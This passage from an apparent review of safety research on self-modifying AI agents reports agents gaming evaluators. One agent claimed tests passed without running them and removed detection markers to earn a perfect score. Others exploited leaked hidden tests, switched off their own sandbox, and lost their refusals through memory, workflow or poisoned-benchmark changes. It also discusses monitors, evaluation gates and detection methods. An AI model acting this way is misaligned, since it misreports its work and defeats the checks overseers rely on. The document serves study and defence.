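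Lin and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They divide self-modifying systems into 25 combinations of component and stage, and judge that 17 of these face critical threats with no effective defence, though this is an expert classification rather than a measurement. They also ran 40 test attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed around self-modification. The effects of all 40 persisted, and the built-in security scanner blocked only one attempt. So an agent's safeguards may not cover the route by which it changes itself. Unlike these tests, the argument about selection does not depend on an attacker.

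### Scoring well without fixing the fault

A side experiment with the DGM produced a clear case of evaluation gaming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the foundation model behind the agents, sometimes made up tool use when its input was very long. It wrote a command and a plausible result as plain text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. The experiment tested whether the DGM's loop could fix this fault.

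The developers gave each agent three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use, and up to 1 more if it then used a real tool in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2. To detect invented tool use, the system inserted special markers whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The developers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification because they had found that agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible.

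A single run of 150 rounds produced two notable agents. One scored 1.67 and reduced the problem. The other scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers that the check relied on, without fixing the problem. A developer who deployed the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that gamed the evaluator.

The agent did this without crossing the developers' evaluation boundary. They had put the checking code out of its reach, but the check relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit. This is also the closest thing in these experiments to the loss that Lin and colleagues describe, since monitoring code disappeared from an agent and the agent's score went up. One run with three tasks cannot show how often this happens. Similar behaviour was already known in 2023, when the developers of the Self-Taught Optimizer reported that it sometimes wrote programs that switched off their own sandbox.

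An agent can also game an evaluator without editing anything. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran hyperagents on Polyglot-style coding tasks and discovered an accidental leak. The agent's container included the project's version history, and a later entry in that history held the hidden tests and the reference solution. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the DGM. The hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and agreed with the proposed fix.

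The leak casts some doubt on the Polyglot gains that both systems reported. Those runs used o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Roesner and Kohno think these older models may not have exploited it. Rescoring the evolved agents with the leak closed would show whether the gains depended on it. The leak also suggests that developers should re-examine an evaluation boundary whenever they change the foundation model, since a more capable model may exploit a gap that an earlier one did not. Self-modification could then make the problem worse, because an agent whose scaffold encouraged it to search the version history would score higher and have more descendants.

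### Drift without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how self-modification affects safety. They call it "misevolution" when an agent changes itself in unintended ways, with undesirable or harmful results. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls its model and combines the answers).

To test the effect of changing weights, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training. In one system, Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All the models that trained on their own data became less safe on standard safety tests, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually. The change was more striking in an agent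 that operates a computer, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training but did neither afterwards.

The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies based on its experience. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced the harmful result, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of requests, the agent with the strategies neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

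The strategies came from ordinary programming work. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it fits the present case. This is plausible, since notes on how to finish coding tasks may make a model more likely to finish whatever comes next. Alternatively, any long passage about programming might make the model less likely to refuse. Giving the agent unrelated technical text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

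Another experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model received a memory of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe, meaning that they followed whatever had earned good ratings at the expense of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. However, the researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment shows that misleading memories can cause unsafe answers but doesn't measure how often an agent would form such memories itself.

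A longer simulation suggests how such a memory can arise. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of conversations and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. An evaluator who tested the agent at round 50 would have seen no warning of the change.

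Experiments on workflow changes come closest to the selection argument. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, to improve a Qwen2.5-72B agent's scores on a set of programming problems. After 20 rounds, they tested the best workflow on harmful requests. The refusal rate had dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked innocuous. It generated three answers and chose one, but it tended to favour more detailed answers, even when they were more harmful.

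Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. That would happen 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a sensible engineering change can remove most refusals without altering any safety rule.

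Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each problem. For the memory problem, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. For the workflow problem, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety at the step that combines the answers.

| Experiment | Measure | Before self-modification | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
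| Coding agent with memory | Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| 40 cases with past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Evolved workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Evolved workflow | Attack success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

All the repairs improved safety, but none restored it to its original level. Further safety training of one Absolute Zero model's weights raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original share.

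Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent could build a tool for the harmless first task and reuse it on the second, which might be sensitive. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary precaution. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent stores it and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

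Agents were worse still at spotting malicious code in software from the internet. The best of six models refused to adopt the software in only 7.28% of 371 test cases. The figure rose to 69.0% when the prompt told that model to check for safety and refuse unsafe projects. These cases involve an attacker, and an agent that never modified itself could make the same mistake when installing software. But a self-modifying agent may keep the malicious code as a tool for all its later work.

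None of these agents could edit its optimiser, and most of the experiments had no safety code to delete. The agents' safety depended mainly on the foundation model's trained tendency to refuse, which changes elsewhere in the system weakened or bypassed. Locking the files that contain explicit safety rules would therefore not have prevented most of these losses, but testing safety after each change would have detected many of them.

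### Newer models, and a case where safety held up

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated those memory and tool experiments on eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both studies come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

Ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in 10% to 20% of the 40 cases without memories and in 62.5% to 80% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in either condition, which suggests that the problem is avoidable, although 40 cases are too few to show that the model is immune. The results also depended heavily on the kind of task. With memories, the other ten models gave unsafe answers in 90% or 100% of the customer service cases but in no more than 60% of the finance cases.

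The tool results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, compared with zero before self-modification. But they count a case only if the agent reuses a tool it stored earlier, so an agent with no stored tools scores zero by definition. This makes the comparison with zero uninformative, although the 24% to 56% rate is still informative on its own.

The effect of safety reminders varied widely between models. With a reminder in the prompt, the share of malicious software that Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted fell from 86% to 3%, while Kimi K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. In the memory cases, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's average rate of unsafe answers from 62.5% to 32.5%, but Seed-OSS-36B's rose from 77.5% to 82.5%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reminder that works with one foundation model will work with another.

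Liu and colleagues also report an experiment in which self-modification did not make agents less safe. The experiment used OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on a user's own computer. For 48 hours, agents read and wrote posts on Moltbook, a discussion site for such agents, and could edit their own files, including the SOUL file, which holds an agent's core instructions. How much they edited the SOUL file depended on the foundation model and the initial instructions. Agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 were especially active, while agents whose instructions put security first mostly left the file alone.

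The researchers then gave four models the SOUL file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had edited. They tested each model on 30 web pages containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent.

| Model | Successful attacks with the initial file | Successful attacks with the edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
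| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

No model did worse with the edited file, and two did noticeably better. The table lists four models, but all of them received the same file, so the experiment tested only one agent's edits. Three of the four models were using instructions that another model had written. Agents also saved what they learned on Moltbook to notes, logs and code, which the experiment did not test.

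These results most likely differ from the misevolution results because the agents learned from different material. When Liu and colleagues had an agent classify Moltbook's 100 most popular posts, it found 34 about safety awareness and 12 about attacks. They suspect that people had deliberately influenced what appeared on the site. An agent that turns what it reads into instructions would probably become more careful there, and might become less careful on a site full of bad advice. In the misevolution experiments, the agents learned from success at tasks or from user ratings, which did not encourage caution.

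The studies also tested different skills. An agent might get better at resisting hidden instructions on a web page while getting worse at refusing a user's harmful requests. No evaluator scored the Moltbook agents' edits or decided which to keep, so that experiment does not show whether selection removes safeguards. It is still evidence against any claim that self-modification must make agents less safe.

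### Benchmarks that teach a bad habit

In the experiments described so far, the evaluator was incomplete, but nobody had tampered with it. Roesner and Kohno studied what happens when somebody does. They start from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that inserts a hidden flaw into other programs and into new versions of itself. The source code is clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the flaw, and recompiling it doesn't remove the flaw because the compiler puts it back.

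In Roesner and Kohno's version, the attacker supplies a poisoned benchmark, a set of coding tasks that encourages insecure code. The attacker controls the tasks and the scoring but can't alter the agent or its foundation model. Such an attack could happen if a developer downloaded a public benchmark without checking it. The attack succeeds if the agent modifies itself and then writes insecure code on ordinary tasks that neither request nor reward it.

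They tried this on the DGM, on hyperagents and on the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which improves by rewriting the instructions it gives to its own coding component. The main experiments looked at one bad habit, which was leaving out a routine security check on web connections. After each run, they gave an evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of the starting agents showed the habit.

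| System | Foundation model | Insecure solutions after each poisoned run | Insecure solutions after each clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM with altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM with altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
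| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | None reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

The contrast between poisoned and clean runs is strong evidence that the benchmark caused the habit. Because all 30 solutions from a run come from a single agent, it is better to count runs than solutions: 7 of 11 poisoned runs produced an agent with the habit, and none of the 8 clean runs did. The 7 in 11 figure covers only one kind of security flaw, so it is not a general success rate. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds and took only the two most promising to full runs, where the second was much less effective.

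The DGM needed the most help from the researchers. Its original diagnosis prompt asks for general improvements to the agent, and in preliminary trials with that prompt the DGM did not produce the kind of tool the attack requires. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker could not have done. The DGM's developers had worded the original prompt partly to discourage agents from specialising in the benchmark, and this wording seems to have given some protection against poisoning too. The experiments did not isolate the wording's effect, because the systems also differ in other ways.

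The agents also left out the check on tasks that did not resemble the benchmark. On five larger tasks that needed a web connection only incidentally, the seven affected agents each left it out in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the description mentioned a secure connection, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address implied one. A second poisoned benchmark, which taught agents to skip a check on signed data, had a more mixed effect, with insecure solutions ranging from 15 of 48 for SICA to 43 of 48 for the altered DGM.

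Roesner and Kohno also tested whether more self-modification would remove the behaviour. They took one affected agent from each system and let it evolve for another four to roughly ten generations on different benchmarks.

| Benchmark in the later generations | DGM with altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks again | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
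| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Tasks that penalise this particular habit | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Clean tasks did not help, because an agent with the habit could still solve them. The general security benchmark did not help either, because its one relevant task was worded differently and did not reliably trigger the habit. Only tasks aimed at the specific flaw helped, and a developer has to know what the flaw is to write them. Even with these tasks, only the hyperagent deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version limited to certain cases, and the DGM added a safe tool but left the unsafe one in place.

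On the clean tasks, the bad instruction did not change an agent's score, and it survived in all three systems. A safety check that did not affect the score might survive just as well, at least over a few generations. If so, checks that lower the score are at greater risk, because removing them would raise it.

### Defences against poisoning

Having a model review each edit did not keep the insecure instructions out of SICA, whose three built-in model-based reviewers approved them. When SICA ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part that proposes edits described the behaviour as bad security practice and suggested limiting it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

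Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first bad edit, reasoning that the agent needed it to pass the tests, and half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial with one model, but it suggests that a reviewer that takes the score into account can give way to the same pressure as the optimiser. Roesner and Kohno propose a veto that the outer program enforces regardless of the score.

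Their other proposals are to give the optimiser explicit security guidance, add a trusted set of security tasks to any outside benchmark, and audit both the benchmark and the evolved agent. Ordinary code-scanning tools would easily have caught the flaw in these experiments, though an attacker could choose a subtler one. A more capable foundation model is not a reliable defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the poisoned benchmark in the altered DGM but not in SICA or hyperagents, and it was the only model in the study to exploit the leaked answers.

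The benchmarks in this study contained only poisoned tasks. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect. A developer is more likely to miss a few poisoned tasks, but they would also put less pressure on the agent to change.

### Safety when the optimiser can change

These studies provide very little evidence on what happens to safety when an agent edits its own optimiser. The agents in Shao and colleagues' study changed through fixed procedures. Hyperagents can rewrite their optimisers, but in the poisoned runs the bad instruction was in the part of the agent that solves tasks. The DGM's coding agent also edits itself, so a bad habit could affect its later edits, but the tests counted only insecure solutions to tasks.

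This gap matters because an agent's answers can be a poor indicator of how its optimiser behaves, as the mathematics-grading test showed. An optimiser might become more likely to delete safeguards while the current agent still passes every safety test.

Researchers could test this directly by putting the same safety check into the starting agent of many runs, making the optimiser editable in half of them, and counting how often the check survives. They could then repeat the experiment with an evaluator that penalises losing the check. This would need far more runs than the studies so far have used. If the check survived in all of five runs, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a single loss. At the $22,000 that one DGM run on SWE-bench cost, that comes to about $1.3 million for each version of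 the experiment. Cheaper tasks and shorter runs would lower the cost, and SICA and hyperagents needed only four or five generations to learn an unwanted behaviour from a poisoned benchmark. But short runs could miss slow losses, such as the gradual decline that Shao and colleagues saw over 200 steps of training.

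## Evaluation boundaries in practice: what they guarantee and what they leave open

A safety check inside an agent works only if every edit preserves it, while a limit enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on those edits. If an agent's container has no network connection, rewriting the agent's code will not create one. Some guarantees can therefore hold for every agent in an unbounded design space, and computer security research helps show which ones.

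### Rules that hold whatever code runs inside

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The monitor can use information only about the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, not about its later steps or what it would have done with different inputs.

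One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by recording whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stopping the program at its first attempt to send. This works equally well for a ten-line script and for a program that an optimiser has just written, because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide in advance, for every program, whether it would break the rule.

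Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can judge each run without comparing it with other runs. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps and be impossible to correct later. Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", but the term covers any rule that a specified thing must never happen, whether or not that thing is dangerous.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
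|---|---|---|
| No messages after reading a file | Yes | The violation shows at the attempt to send |
| Only authorised users may open a file | Yes | The violation shows at the attempt to open it |
| Every customer who pays is eventually served | No | However long the wait so far, service may still come |
| Nobody waits more than 100 steps for a resource | Yes | The monitor can stop the program before the next step |
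| Nobody waits more than 100 seconds for a resource | No | The monitor cannot stop the clock |
| Nobody can work out a secret from the output | No | It depends on what the output would have been in other runs |

The monitor also has to observe every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from tampering by the program. Observing every step may be the hardest of these. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and the rule has to list them all. He also describes monitors that developers insert into the program's code, which adds less overhead at run time. This is risky with a self-modifying agent, because the agent could remove the monitor unless an outer program restored it after every edit.

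Basin (2012) describes later proposals for monitors that can insert or suppress a program's actions as well as stop it. Such a monitor could, for instance, turn a deletion into a move to a backup folder and let the agent carry on.

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, developers can often enforce a stricter one. For example, blocking all network traffic stops secrets from leaving over the network, but it also blocks every legitimate message.

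A monitor can enforce rules on a self-modifying agent such as "never write to the scoring files" and "never spend more than $4". It cannot enforce "the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests", because checking that requires comparing different runs. It also cannot enforce "the score reflects real ability", because that is not a rule about the agent's steps.

### The Infinity Machine

Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the Infinity Machine and tested it in October 2026. Its evaluation boundary is unusually explicit, and he reports in detail where the scoring failed. The system looks for solutions that can be checked by a program or against real data, such as smaller quantum circuits or signs of planets in measurements of starlight. It can also edit its own prompts, tools, notes and optimiser, but not the scorers, the hidden data, the archive or the budget. Ganesan's principle was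 to let the agent change anything it might legitimately need to, except what would let it alter its own grade.

Agents work in one sandbox, and the outer program scores their solutions in another. The outer program keeps its own record of the tools agents use, so it does not depend on their accounts. When a task has hidden data, agents see only a public score, and a private score decides the result. For problems with an exact answer, the two scores are the same.

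A change to the system itself goes through these steps:

1. The optimiser edits at most 12 files and states which results it expects to improve.
2. The outer program rejects the edit if it changes a protected file by even one byte.
3. It runs the new version on three ordinary programming tasks and two held-out ones.
4. It accepts the edit only if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version.
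5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it, since so large a gain may be a sign of gaming.

A person can restore any earlier version. Each run also has a spending cap, normally $4, which the system checks before every call to the model. Ganesan added the cap after a single run cost $7.15 and brought the total for a session budgeted at $10 to $13.88.

So far the gate has evaluated only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as listing the search methods already tried and picking a new one. The advice raised the score on the first group of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, so the gate rejected it. The original version of the system therefore produced all the research results. The gate worked as designed on this edit, but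 it has not yet evaluated an edit that removed a safeguard or was meant to game the tests.

The scorers had a much harder time. Agents exploited weaknesses in them four times, usually within a single round.

| Task | Weakness in the scoring | What the agents submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest network that adds 10-digit numbers | Constants in the code did not count as parameters | A 5-parameter network rewritten to have "1 parameter" |
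| Find a larger quantum code | Near misses earned too much partial credit | An invalid code of size 25, which scored 0.813, above the 0.80 for a valid code of size 24 |
| Find signs of planets, first scorer | Claims did not have to be physically possible | Dips of 500% to 1,200% in a star's brightness, and about 90 easy claims of double stars |
| Find signs of planets, second scorer | Credit for one-off events had no upper limit | 240 single events and 39 pairs |

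In each case the scoring code worked as Ganesan had written it, and an agent found an easy way to satisfy it. He saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but he did not systematically search the logs for them.

Hidden data did not prevent the gaming either. When he rescored the first set of planet claims with a stricter scorer, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the private score from 77.5 to 21.75. The private score had been inflated too, probably because it used the same lenient rules. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, and in 8 of those, some or all of the gain came from flaws in a scorer he later corrected.

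In two of the four cases the agents described the weakness themselves, once in a notebook and once when asked what a reviewer might object to. As Ganesan points out, reading agents' notes is a way to find gaming that takes little effort. It works only while the notes are candid, and an optimiser that can edit the instructions for writing notes could make them less candid without affecting any score.

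### Precautions in two related systems

The hyperagents' developers took many of the same precautions. The largest difference is that hyperagents have no gate like the Infinity Machine's.

| Precaution | Infinity Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Off by default | No general access to outside networks |
| Hidden tests | Private score, where the task has hidden data | Separate test tasks, used only for the final evaluation |
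| Resource limits | Spending caps for each run and session | Limits on time, memory and computation |
| Admitting a new version | Gate on protected files, scores and cost | Child must compile |
| Old versions | All can be restored | Archive keeps every child that compiles |
| Records | Outer program logs tool calls | Developers publish prompts, tool calls, code changes and results |

Zhang and colleagues also had people oversee the experiments throughout. They warn that these safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-modifying systems grow more capable, because the systems may change faster than people can audit them. Sandboxes and spending caps don't depend on how fast people can read, so this warning applies mainly to human oversight and log review.

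*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the DGM and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It gives the optimiser more evidence than the log of one failed task by also letting it compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Changing only the scaffold raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The system maximises the expected share of tasks solved. This objective has no term for safety, so it doesn't protect a safeguard that the tasks don't exercise.

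Comparing agents from different branches also makes auditing harder. The optimiser studies how an agent in one branch handled a task and adapts the useful part to an agent in another. In the DGM, an auditor who finds a bad behaviour can trace it to the edit that introduced it and check the descendants of the edited agent. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, the behaviour may also have spread to agents that are not descendants, so the auditor has to check which logs the optimiser read before each edit.

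### What each part of the boundary guarantees

Preventing the agent from writing to the scoring files guarantees that the same code scores every candidate. The evidence the scorer uses needs the same protection. In the DGM's gaming case, the agent removed the markers that the scoring code relied on without changing the code, so a byte-by-byte comparison of the scoring files would not have caught it. The Infinity Machine's own log of tool calls is better protected against this kind of tampering because the agent's code does not produce it.

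Secret test tasks rule out memorised answers only if no information about the tests reaches the agent or its optimiser. No monitor can enforce that condition exactly, so developers use stricter rules, such as keeping the test files out of the agent's container. The leaked Polyglot solutions showed that even this is easy to get wrong. The Infinity Machine also reuses its two held-out tasks for every proposed edit, so they become less secret if the optimiser learns which edits passed.

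A sandbox contains an agent's effects if it covers every route to the outside world. Without a network connection, containment depends mostly on whether the container itself is secure. But some tasks need a connection. In the autonomous mode of The Infinity Machine, agents choose their own research problems, and two kinds of agent then go online to check what others have already published. An agent that can request a web page can usually also put information into the request, so read-only access prevents outward effects only if something also restricts what the requests contain. Containment also ends when a developer deploys an evolved agent outside the sandbox.

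Spending caps are among the easiest limits to enforce, but they cover only the spending they measure. In the Infinity Machine's attempt to train a better small language model, the model calls cost $9.47 and the separate bill for processors was $25 or more. Sessions can also exceed their budget, because it only stops new runs from starting. A $10 session that had spent $9.90 could start two runs at $4 each and end near $18. A cap guarantees that a run will stop, but the agent may leave its work in an unusable state, so the Infinity Machine tells agents to keep their latest solution saved at all times.

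Recovering an old version of the agent requires a copy of everything that shaped its behaviour, stored where the agent cannot change it. That includes its code, notes and memory, and the foundation model, which its owner may have withdrawn. Restoring the agent does not undo what it did in the meantime, such as sending an email. Someone also has to notice that something went wrong, which may take longer if the evaluator is poor.

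### A scorer that ran backwards

All these guarantees can hold even when the score is wrong. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, for example, one agent chooses a problem and writes the scorer, and other agents and the outer program check it. In one run, the problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180.

The agent that wrote the scorer entered the two ends of the score range in the wrong order. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the scorer passed every check:

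- The outer program ran it on eight networks with known outcomes, and it gave the right result for each.
- A second agent wrote 23 invalid solutions designed to fool it, and it rejected them all.
- A third agent, which never saw the scorer, wrote its own program and confirmed that the final network was valid.

These checks tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks, rejected invalid ones and counted comparisons correctly, but none tested whether better networks scored higher. The mistake did no harm because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated the network as worse than earlier ones and left it out of the final report. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on another task, and he now recommends checking that better known solutions receive higher scores.

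An untampered evaluator can also fail a correct answer. At one point, the sandbox that scored solutions had a fixed memory limit of 2 gigabytes, which stopped the evaluation of a valid quantum state. In a self-modifying system, an error like that would select against agents whose solutions are correct but demanding to evaluate.

Testing the evaluator on known cases mainly helps catch the kinds of errors those cases represent. The final planet scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and none of 80 random fake claims. Even with no mistakes on the 80 fakes, its true rate of accepting random fakes could be nearly 4%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, agents that search for high scores concentrate their claims where the scorer is weakest, rather than submitting random fakes.

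### Two optimisers with equal scores

Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files outside its project. Two edited versions of its optimiser, A and B, each produce one child agent. B's new instructions include removing code that never runs in the logs. No test task calls for deleting outside files, so the confirmation step never ran, and B removed it. Both children solve 27 of 60 test tasks, although only A's child still asks for confirmation.

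The evaluator gives the two children equal scores. A gate that checks scores and cost would accept both, and a selection rule based on scores would treat them alike. Using imp@k to measure the optimisers would not help, because it measures only how much better an optimiser's products do on the scored tasks.

Suppose the developer writes a task that calls for such a deletion and runs A's child on it 100 times, and the child asks for confirmation every time. If the child's true rate of failing to ask were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.03. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate near 3% at 95% confidence. If the agent made 1,000 such deletions a month, about 30 could go ahead without approval. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to deletions like those in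 the test.

These runs also test a child, and they provide very little evidence about optimiser A. If A has produced one child and that child kept the step, the developer cannot rule out, at the same level of confidence, that A removes the step from up to 95% of its children. To show that the step has at least a 90% chance of surviving 50 generations, the developer would need about 1,400 children that all kept it.

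It is much easier to move the confirmation step outside the agent. An external monitor could hold every deletion of files outside the project until a person approves it. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can detect a violation when the agent tries to delete a file, and neither optimiser could remove the step. Developers can do this only for safeguards that they can state as rules about actions. They could not do this for a tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the monitor would first have to recognise which requests were harmful.

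### Behaviour that depends on being tested

An agent may also behave differently in tests and in use, even without any intention to deceive. Optimisers read the logs of earlier evaluations and could easily derive from them an instruction such as "in folders named testbed, ask before deleting anything". The agent would then pass the deletion test every time but delete files in other folders without asking.

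Developers can look for the problem by varying the folder names and other incidental details, copying the settings of real projects, and comparing the agent's logs in use with its logs in testing. More runs of the same test would not reveal it. If the behaviour depends on something specific, such as a particular 20-digit number in the input, random testing has practically no chance of triggering it. Reading the scaffold might still reveal the dependence, since the scaffold is mostly text, but this would not work if the dependence were in edited weights.

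### Small losses that add up

Even if every new version is retested, safety can decline over many generations, depending on which earlier version the gate uses for comparison. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 90% on a set of safety tasks, and the gate accepts any child that scores no more than one percentage point below its parent. If each generation uses the whole allowance, the score falls to 10% after 80 generations, even though every edit passes the gate. Comparing each child with the original agent, with the same allowance, would keep the score from falling below 89%.

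If each edit slightly improved performance on the coding tasks but worsened it on the safety tasks, that could produce such a steady decline, which chance alone would not.

A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. If two agents are tested independently, each needs about 7,500 tasks for a fall from 90% to 89% to be twice its standard error. With only 100 tasks each, a fall from 90% to 70% is more than three times its standard error. A gate that compares each child with the original agent can therefore detect a total loss built up from steps that may be too small to detect between parent and child.

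The Infinity Machine's gate compares each new version with the current one, so its limits can drift in the same way. Ten accepted edits that each raised the cost by half would multiply it by about 58. The review of large gains has the same weakness, because a person reviews a suspicious gain of 0.4 if it comes from one edit, but not if it comes from two edits of 0.2 each. Measuring the total change from a fixed earlier version would catch both problems.

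With a fixed baseline, an agent can lose improvements it has already made. An agent that had risen to 97% could fall to 89% and still pass. Wang and colleagues' two-gate rule avoids both problems by requiring each edit to show an improvement larger than the likely error. However, it also rejects many good edits.

The tests may also stop being informative. The Infinity Machine already scores 1.000 on its two held-out tasks, so those tasks can show a loss of ability but not a gain. If a later version learned to do something new, such as controlling a web browser, all five gate tasks might give the same results as before.

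### Should the evaluator change as well?

One reason to let the evaluator change along with the agents is that tests go out of date. Zhang and colleagues keep their evaluator fixed to make the experiments more stable and safer, but they also think this limits how far the system can improve. They propose generating new tasks to match the agents' growing abilities, and letting agents modify how the system evaluates and selects them. Their hope for safe, self-accelerating systems depends on working out the safety questions first.

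The Infinity Machine provides some evidence in favor of changing evaluators. In a chip-design task, the score reached its maximum once a design used half as much energy as the original. Both agents in the first round passed that point in their first run, so later agents had nothing to gain until Ganesan extended the scale. He also rewrote the planet scorer four times, twice to close loopholes that agents had exploited. If he had kept the original scorer, agents would have gone on earning credit for impossible planets.

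The argument for a fixed evaluator is that it keeps scores comparable. If tasks get easier over time, scores may rise even though the agents are no better, and comparing a later agent with the original means little unless both took the same tests. If agents can edit the tests, selection may also favour agents that make the tests easier.

Even a mild change in how tasks are chosen can affect comparisons between agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the same set of tasks and pass-or-fail scoring, but when it chooses an agent's next task, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed. This finds weaknesses faster, but two agents' success rates may come from tasks of different difficulty, at least until both have attempted most of the set. An agent that solves 50% of a hard selection may be better than one that solves 60% of an ordinary one.

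Asking who may change the evaluator resolves much of the disagreement. Ganesan often changed his scorers, but the agents being scored could not change them. Outside the autonomous mode, agents can propose a new evaluator, but it takes effect only after a person approves it.

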